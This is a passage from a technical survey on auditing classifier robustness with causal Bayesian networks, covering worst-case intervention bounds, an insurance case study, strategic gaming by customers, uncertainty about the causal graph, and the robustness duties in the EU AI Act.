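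Finding the worst shift exactly is difficult, so Thams and colleagues approximate the classifier's expected loss with a quadratic function around the present situation. Efficient algorithms can find the worst shift under this approximation. In the three-variable network, let $\delta$ be the increase in the log-odds that a risk-seeking driver takes the class. The false-negative probability is then approximately

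$$0.036+0.0108\,\delta+0.0043\,\delta^2.$$

The slope, 0.0108, is the share of drivers who are risk-seeking multiplied by the covariance, within that group, between taking the class and being a false negative. An auditor can estimate it from records of attitudes, attendance and errors, without an accident table. But the records must include every variable the shifting mechanism depends on, and insurers rarely know their customers' attitude to risk.

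For $\delta=1$, attendance rises from 10% to 23%, and the approximation gives 5.1% false negatives instead of the exact 5.2%. If attendance rises to 80%, it gives 13.0% instead of 12.0%. As attendance approaches 100%, the approximation grows without limit, although the true probability never exceeds 14.4%. Thams and colleagues derive a bound on the approximation error and apply the method to a classifier that predicts gender from images. The method is best suited to finding small shifts that do unexpected damage.

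### A Bayesian network fed by neural detectors

Sometimes the inputs of a Bayesian network come from other models. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, study systems in which neural networks detect features of an image and a reasoning layer combines their outputs. (A later version is titled *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*.) For example, one network detects cats and another detects animals. If an attacker alters an image so that only the cat detector responds, the reasoning layer can lower the probability of a cat, because every cat is an animal.

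The certificate has two stages. The first limits how much each detector's output can change, using *randomized smoothing*, which averages the output over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker can change the image by at most $C$, an output of $p$ stays between

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tfrac{C}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\tfrac{C}{\sigma}\right),$$

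where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p=0.9$ and $C=\sigma$, the range is 0.61 to 0.99.

The second stage bounds how much the final probability can change when all the detector outputs vary within their ranges. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a general Bayesian network, computing this bound is at least as hard as estimating the probability itself. Their proof multiplies the odds of the final event by an adjustable factor. The probability is most sensitive to this factor when it is at 50%, so an efficient robustness test could be used to find the factor that brings it there. The original odds are the reciprocal of that factor. For an event with a probability of 3.6%, the factor would be about 27.

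The problem is much easier if the network is a binary tree, in which every node combines two separate branches. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the probabilities that the two inputs are true. If the inputs play interchangeable roles, the probability at their shared node is

$$F=A_0+A_1(y_1+y_2)+(A_2-A_1)\,y_1y_2,$$

where the constants come from the node's table. Its highest and lowest values become the range for the next node up, and so on to the root. The result is exact because the two branches share no detectors.

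Yang and colleagues' rule for finding these values wrongly treats the point where both slopes are zero as a maximum or minimum. $F$ is linear in each input separately, so that point is a saddle, and the extremes are always at the corners of the allowed ranges. Suppose the node is true when exactly one input is true, and each input's probability of being true can range from 0.1 to 0.9. The published rule gives a maximum of 0.5, but probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.82. An auditor should evaluate all four corners.

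Their experiments use a different reasoning layer, a Markov logic network, which consists of weighted logical rules. The network combined 25 detectors for primate species and groups, using rules such as that every gorilla is a great ape. In one test, with $C=\sigma=0.25$ and an attack on 10% of the detectors, they could certify a correct prediction in 85% of cases, compared with 53% without the rules. With half of the detectors under attack, the figures were 60% and 52%. The rules helped in both cases, but these results don't show how well the method for Bayesian trees works in practice.

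The certificate covers bounded changes to one image, with the reasoning layer fixed. Like a flip count, it does not bound the error rate in a changed population.

### The methods compared

| Method | Causal graph needed? | Guarantee or estimate | Change covered | Scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit bound (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Guaranteed upper bound | Any new tables for chosen variables, and added arrows | 248 parameters in one pass |
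| Full sensitivity analysis (Chan and Darwiche) | Yes, if changes stand for interventions | Exact | New entries in a few tables | About $10^7$ passes for the same 248 parameters |
| Sum of separate effects | Yes, if changes stand for interventions | Estimate, too high or too low | New entries, one table at a time | Two tables in a worked example |
| Safe and unsafe regions (Salmani and Katoen) | Yes, if changes stand for interventions | Guarantee, with some regions undecided | Ranges for entries in any tables | Several hundred parameters |
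| Distance bound | No | Guarantee within the chosen distance | Any change within that distance | Any number of variables, given the current error rate |
| Parametric robustness set (Thams and colleagues) | Only what each shifting variable depends on | Estimate, with a bound on the approximation error | Small shifts in chosen mechanisms | An image classifier |
| Reasoning layer with neural detectors (Yang and colleagues) | No, only the reasoning network | Exact for binary trees if all corners are checked | Bounded changes to one input | 25 detectors, with a Markov logic network |

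## Carrying out an audit, and what its result depends on

Once the circuit is built, the circuit bound takes seconds to compute. Most of the work in an audit is choosing the graph, the intervention set, the event and the threshold, and a different choice can change the result from a certificate to a refusal.

### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the classifier and record its decision function. If the insurer refits the classifier later and any label changes, the auditor has to repeat the check.
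2. Draw the causal graph, including causes that nobody records, such as risk attitude. Give a reason for each arrow and for each plausible arrow left out.
3. Decide which tables may change, how freely, and which variables may gain new parents.
4. State the bad event and the threshold.
5. Compile the circuit and compute the event's probability with the original tables. Compare it with past records.
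6. Compute the upper and lower bounds.
7. Examine the witness and ask whether anyone could or would behave that way.
8. Report the bounds together with the graph, the intervention set, the event and the classifier's version.

The auditor should finish steps 1 to 4 before seeing any bound. Otherwise the auditor can easily try several intervention sets and report the most flattering bound. In the insurance study of Wang and colleagues, the upper bound on false negatives is 5.7% if customers can change only their make of car and 13.9% if they can also change two other things.

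Step 5 can expose a bad model early. The INSURANCE network predicts 2.5% false negatives before any intervention. If 10,000 past records showed 4%, the difference would be almost ten standard errors, and the auditor would have to repair the model before going on. A match would be weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model with the wrong arrows can fit the records perfectly.

It also helps to include a set of variables that should make no difference. Wang and colleagues tested one containing the damage to the customer's own car, its anti-theft device and the cost of the other car. Both bounds stayed at the original 2.453% for false negatives and 19.81% for false positives. A change in either would have indicated a mistake in the graph or the code.

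### The insurance case study

The naive Bayes classifier in the case study predicts high medical costs from a customer's age, driving history and make of car. The company fears false negatives, because it would charge these customers too little and then have to pay out. Customers might hide past accidents, choose a different car, or change the cushioning, which is the protection inside the car. Wang and colleagues model all three as structural interventions and report upper bounds on the share of false negatives and on the share of all customers with high costs:

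| What may change | False negatives | High-cost customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Make of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| History and make | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| History and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Make and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Changing the driving history changes only the classifier's predictions, so the share of high-cost customers stays at 7.2%. The classifier misses about a third of these customers before the change and can miss all of them after it.

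Changing the cushioning affects costs but leaves every customer's label the same, because cushioning influences none of the classifier's inputs. False negatives rise because worse cushioning makes injuries more expensive, including those of customers labelled low-risk. Changing the make of car affects both labels and costs, since the make is also one of the classifier's inputs.

Whenever the history can change, the two columns of the table are equal. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier then misses every high-cost customer, but equal upper bounds do not prove this. The true maximum for false negatives could be 8% where the table has 10.0%, and the classifier would then always catch some high-cost customers. (If both numbers were exact maxima, they would prove that at least one intervention makes the classifier miss everyone.)

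The proof comes from the decision function. Wang and colleagues found that the classifier predicts a low cost for every customer whose driving history is "None", whatever the other inputs are. If all customers present that history, the classifier labels them all low-risk but their costs do not change, so every high-cost customer is a false negative. This holds whatever happens to the make and the cushioning, so when the history can change, the worst case for false negatives equals the worst case for high costs. The same argument also shows that 7.2% is exact when only the history can change.

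The bound would also be 13.9% for a company that labeled everybody low risk. The classifier therefore guarantees no more protection than having no classifier when customers can change all three things.

The company can also use the table to decide what to fix. Checking driving histories against official records would take the history out of the intervention set, but would lower the bound only from 13.9% to 13.0%. Inspecting the cushioning instead would lower it to 10.0%, and doing both would lower it to 5.7%.

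If the company had set a threshold of 8%, it could have issued a certificate for each of the three variables alone. For make and cushioning together, the search found a witness with 11.8% false negatives, so the classifier would fail. It would also fail when all three variables can change, because the same witness is still allowed. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether it would pass for the other two pairs.

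Testing one variable at a time would have missed this failure. Changing the make alone adds at most 3.2 percentage points to the original 2.5%, and changing the cushioning alone adds at most 3.6. Adding both increases to the original gives 9.3%, which is less than the witness's 11.8%.

### Customers who respond to the classifier

In *strategic classification*, people change their inputs to get a better decision. Wang and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues (2020) with connecting this gaming to causal inference. That work looks for classifiers that resist gaming and does not assume a known causal model.

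The auditor can compute the circuit bound without knowing what customers want, because the bound covers every response within the intervention set. To judge how likely the worst case is, the auditor can compare the witness with people's incentives. Every customer would like a clean driving history, because it guarantees the low-risk label. If hiding accidents is easy, 7.2% may be a realistic forecast. Nobody gets a lower premium by downgrading the cushioning, since the classifier does not use it. To reach 6.1%, people would need some other reason to downgrade it, such as manufacturers cutting costs.

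The model also has to distinguish lying about an input from actually changing it. Buying a sturdier car changes both the reported make and the cost of an injury, but lying about the car changes only the reported make. INSURANCE has a single node for the make, and an intervention on it represents a real purchase. To cover lies, the auditor should add a second node for the reported make, use it as the classifier's input and let its probability table change. Driving history doesn't need a second node here because it doesn't affect any other node in the network.

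### Total error and rates

Total error includes both false negatives and false positives, but each bound covers only one of them. Adding the two upper bounds gives a valid bound on total error, but it can be too high. In the three-variable network of drivers, classes and accidents, false negatives peak at 15% when everyone takes the class, and false positives peak at 85% when nobody does. The sum is 100%, but the highest possible total error is 85%, because no single intervention produces both peaks. For the six-variable set on INSURANCE, the bounds are 34.3% and 91.3%, which add up to more than 125%.

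It is better to add a yes-or-no node that equals 1 when the prediction and the outcome differ, and to bound the probability that it equals 1. The node can also reflect unequal costs. If a false negative costs five times as much as a false positive, the node always equals 1 after a false negative and equals 1 with probability 0.2 after a false positive. Multiplying the bound by five gives the highest expected cost, in units of one false positive.

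Rates are harder to bound because they are ratios, and an intervention can change both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the insurer entering a new market with an unknown share of risk-seeking drivers wants to know what share of the drivers it labels low risk could have accidents. False negatives, the drivers labeled low risk who have accidents, make up at most 4% of all drivers, when everyone is cautious, and the low-risk group makes up at least 10%, when everyone is risk-seeking. Dividing 4% by 10% gives a bound of 40%, which is loose because the two extremes cannot occur together. The true worst case is 30%, when all drivers are risk-seeking.

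The auditor can test a limit $\rho$ on such a rate directly. Let $B$ be the group, here the drivers with a low-risk label, and let $A$ be the members of $B$ who have an accident. Add a yes-or-no node $R$ that equals 1 with probability 1 for cases in $A$, with probability 0 for the rest of $B$, and with probability $\rho$ for everyone outside $B$. Then

$$P(R=1)=P(A)+\rho\,(1-P(B)),$$

which is at most $\rho$ exactly when $P(A)\le\rho\,P(B)$. If the upper bound on $P(R=1)$ is no higher than $\rho$, the rate stays within the limit under every intervention in the set. With $\rho=0.35$, the highest value of $P(R=1)$ in the new market is $0.03+0.35\times0.9=0.345$, so the auditor can certify a limit that simple division could not. The circuit keeps $\rho$ as a symbol, so testing another limit takes one more pass.

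### Two graphs that fit the same data

If two yes-or-no variables, $X$ and $Y$, agree in 90% of cases and each value is equally common, a classifier that predicts $Y$ equals $X$ gives false negatives in 5% of cases. If an intervention then sets $X$ to 0 for everyone, the classifier always predicts 0, and every case with $Y=1$ is a false negative.

If $Y$ causes $X$, forcing $X$ does not change $Y$. Half of all cases still have $Y=1$, so false negatives rise to 50%. If $X$ causes $Y$, forcing $X$ also changes $Y$, and only 10% of cases have $Y=1$, so false negatives are 10%. Both graphs reproduce the original data exactly. These rates are the worst cases over every parametric intervention on $X$, so at a threshold of 20% the auditor must refuse a certificate with the first graph but issues one with the second. The upper and lower bounds would coincide in both audits, and further computation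 could not show which graph is wrong.

An experiment could distinguish the two graphs. If the auditor set $X$ to 0 for 20 randomly chosen people, about ten of them would have $Y=1$ under the first graph and about two under the second. For the driving class, this would mean paying for a random group to attend and counting their accidents.

Hidden causes widen the range of possible results. If an unrecorded trait influences both variables and $X$ has no effect on $Y$, false negatives again reach 50%. If the trait is present and $X$ also affects $Y$, false negatives can be anywhere from 5% to 55%. The half of the population that already has $X=0$ contributes 5 percentage points in any case. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, because the data contain no information about what their $Y$ would be if $X$ were 0. An auditor who is willing to accept 55% therefore needs no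 graph for this intervention.

A hidden cause does no harm if the auditor includes it in the model with a correct table. INSURANCE does this for risk aversion, which the company cannot observe. If the auditor left risk attitude out of the three-variable network, the class could appear to prevent accidents, and the bound on false negatives would then be 7% instead of 15%.

### Certifying over several graphs

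When experts disagree about the graph, the auditor can repeat the computation for each candidate and keep the highest upper bound:

$$U=\max_{\mathcal G}U_{\mathcal G}.$$

If every candidate graph's bound is below the threshold, the certificate holds as long as at least one of the graphs is right. Averaging the bounds would not give a guarantee, even if they were weighted by how plausible each graph is.

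In the $X$ and $Y$ example, this approach gives 50% and the classifier fails. In the three-variable network, three graphs fit the data equally well: the original, the version in which the class changes attitudes, and one whose arrows run from accident to attitude to class. If the class table may change, their worst-case false-negative probabilities are 15%, 7% and 15%, so a certificate at a threshold of 16% holds whichever of the three is correct. The third graph makes little sense, but including it doesn't raise the maximum. However, all three assume that only attitude connects the class with accidents.

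If experts disagree about what influences a changeable variable, the auditor needs only one circuit, because a structural intervention can add all the proposed parents, provided that they create no cycle. The variable's own table is free anyway, so its original parents no longer matter.

This does not help with arrows that lead out of a changeable variable. If INSURANCE had no arrow from cushioning to medical cost, changing the cushioning would have no effect, so the bound would stay at the original share of false negatives.

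The number of candidate graphs can also become unmanageable. Ten variables connected in a tree, with no variable having two parents, allow ten graphs that data cannot distinguish. If every pair of the ten is connected, there are about 3.6 million. Compiling a thousand graphs would take a little over two hours at 8 seconds each, the time taken for the structural circuit for INSURANCE, but an auditor with millions of candidates has to use expert knowledge to narrow them to the serious ones.

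### Categories that hide a change

The circuits need variables with a finite number of values, so the auditor has to divide quantities such as mileage into categories. The model then doesn't represent changes in people's behavior that stay within a category.

Suppose an insurer classifies everyone who drives under 10,000 miles a year as low risk and gives them a discount. These drivers average 6,000 miles, and 4% of them have an accident. Once the discount becomes known, people who used to drive 12,000 miles cut back to just below the limit, where the accident probability is 7%. The model uses a single accident probability of 4% for the whole category, so its bound on false negatives is 4% even if everyone moves below the limit, but the real figure could approach 7%.

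Narrower categories near the limit reduce this error but make the circuit larger. The auditor could also use the credal sets described earlier to let the accident probability for the category vary between the lowest and highest values within it.

The outcome is also divided into categories. In the case study, a medical cost just above a thousand falls in the same category as one of several hundred thousand. A certificate for 7.2% false negatives therefore limits how many customers the company underestimates, but it does not limit the company's losses.

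### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A set that is too wide leads to refusals that may have little to do with real risks. The six-variable set on INSURANCE lets every customer's social status and attitude to risk take any value, and witnesses reach 33% false negatives and 91% false positives. A company planning to enter an unfamiliar market may want to know this, but such a set is hard to justify for a company that keeps its present customers.

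A set that is too narrow is more dangerous, because it can produce a certificate that fails in practice. The two-car example showed this for do-interventions. Changes in who is in the population are another common source of error. Suppose that half of the drivers who skipped the class leave the insurer because their premiums are high. No driver's behavior has changed, but attendance among the remaining risk-seeking drivers rises from 10% to 18%, attendance among cautious drivers rises from 80% to 89%, and the share of risk-seeking drivers falls from 40% to 29%. An intervention set that covers only the class table does not include this shift, because the table for risk attitude has also changed.

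If the insurer also drops drivers after an accident, the accident table changes too, and the class and accidents may become dependent in a way the graph rules out. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) likewise lists selection bias and newly added variables among the shifts that interventions do not naturally represent.

### Can a robust system do without a causal model?

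Richens and Everitt prove that no learning method can make the graph unnecessary for a demanding kind of robustness. Their decision maker learns what has changed in the environment and must then choose well without retraining. *Regret* is the shortfall in expected payoff compared with the best possible decision rule for the new situation. If regret is zero for a large set of changes, the decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak arrows.

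The example with $X$ and $Y$ shows why. Suppose a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, and the decision maker learns that somebody has forced $X$ to 0. If $Y$ causes $X$, half of all cases have $Y=1$, so predicting 1 has the lower expected loss. If $X$ causes $Y$, only 10% do, so predicting 0 has the lower expected loss. An observer can therefore tell from the decision which graph the decision maker relies on. The general proof uses the same idea. It mixes two interventions in varying proportions to find where the best decision switches. These switching points determine the probabilities in the network.

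The theorem assumes that the decision maker can cope with every mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. It also assumes that the model includes all common causes and that the best decision depends on the environment. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions. Finally, the decision must not influence the environment, which an insurance premium might well do. A later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that influence the environment.

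An algorithm could guarantee low regret under all these changes from ordinary records alone only if those records determined the causal graph. In general they do not, as $X$ and $Y$ show, so an auditor also needs experiments or further assumptions.

The theorem does not imply that a certified classifier has learned a causal model. A certificate covers one fixed decision function and one kind of event, and does not compare the classifier with the best rule for each situation. For example, a classifier that labels everybody high risk has no false negatives under any intervention, so it gets a perfect certificate without having learned anything.

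### What the EU AI Act requires

Robustness is also becoming a legal duty for high-risk AI systems in the EU. Article 15 of the Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

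These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. These systems include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, so the new date would apply to a loan classifier like those Stepka and colleagues checked against expert rules. For high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The amendment gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for its changes.

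Article 15 does not prescribe a method of verification, such as a causal model or a worst-case bound. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) offers its legal and technical analysis as a contribution to that work. A provider could submit a certificate as evidence that a classifier withstands people's attempts to game it, but would still have to argue that the threshold is "appropriate" and that the intervention set covers the ways people are likely to respond.
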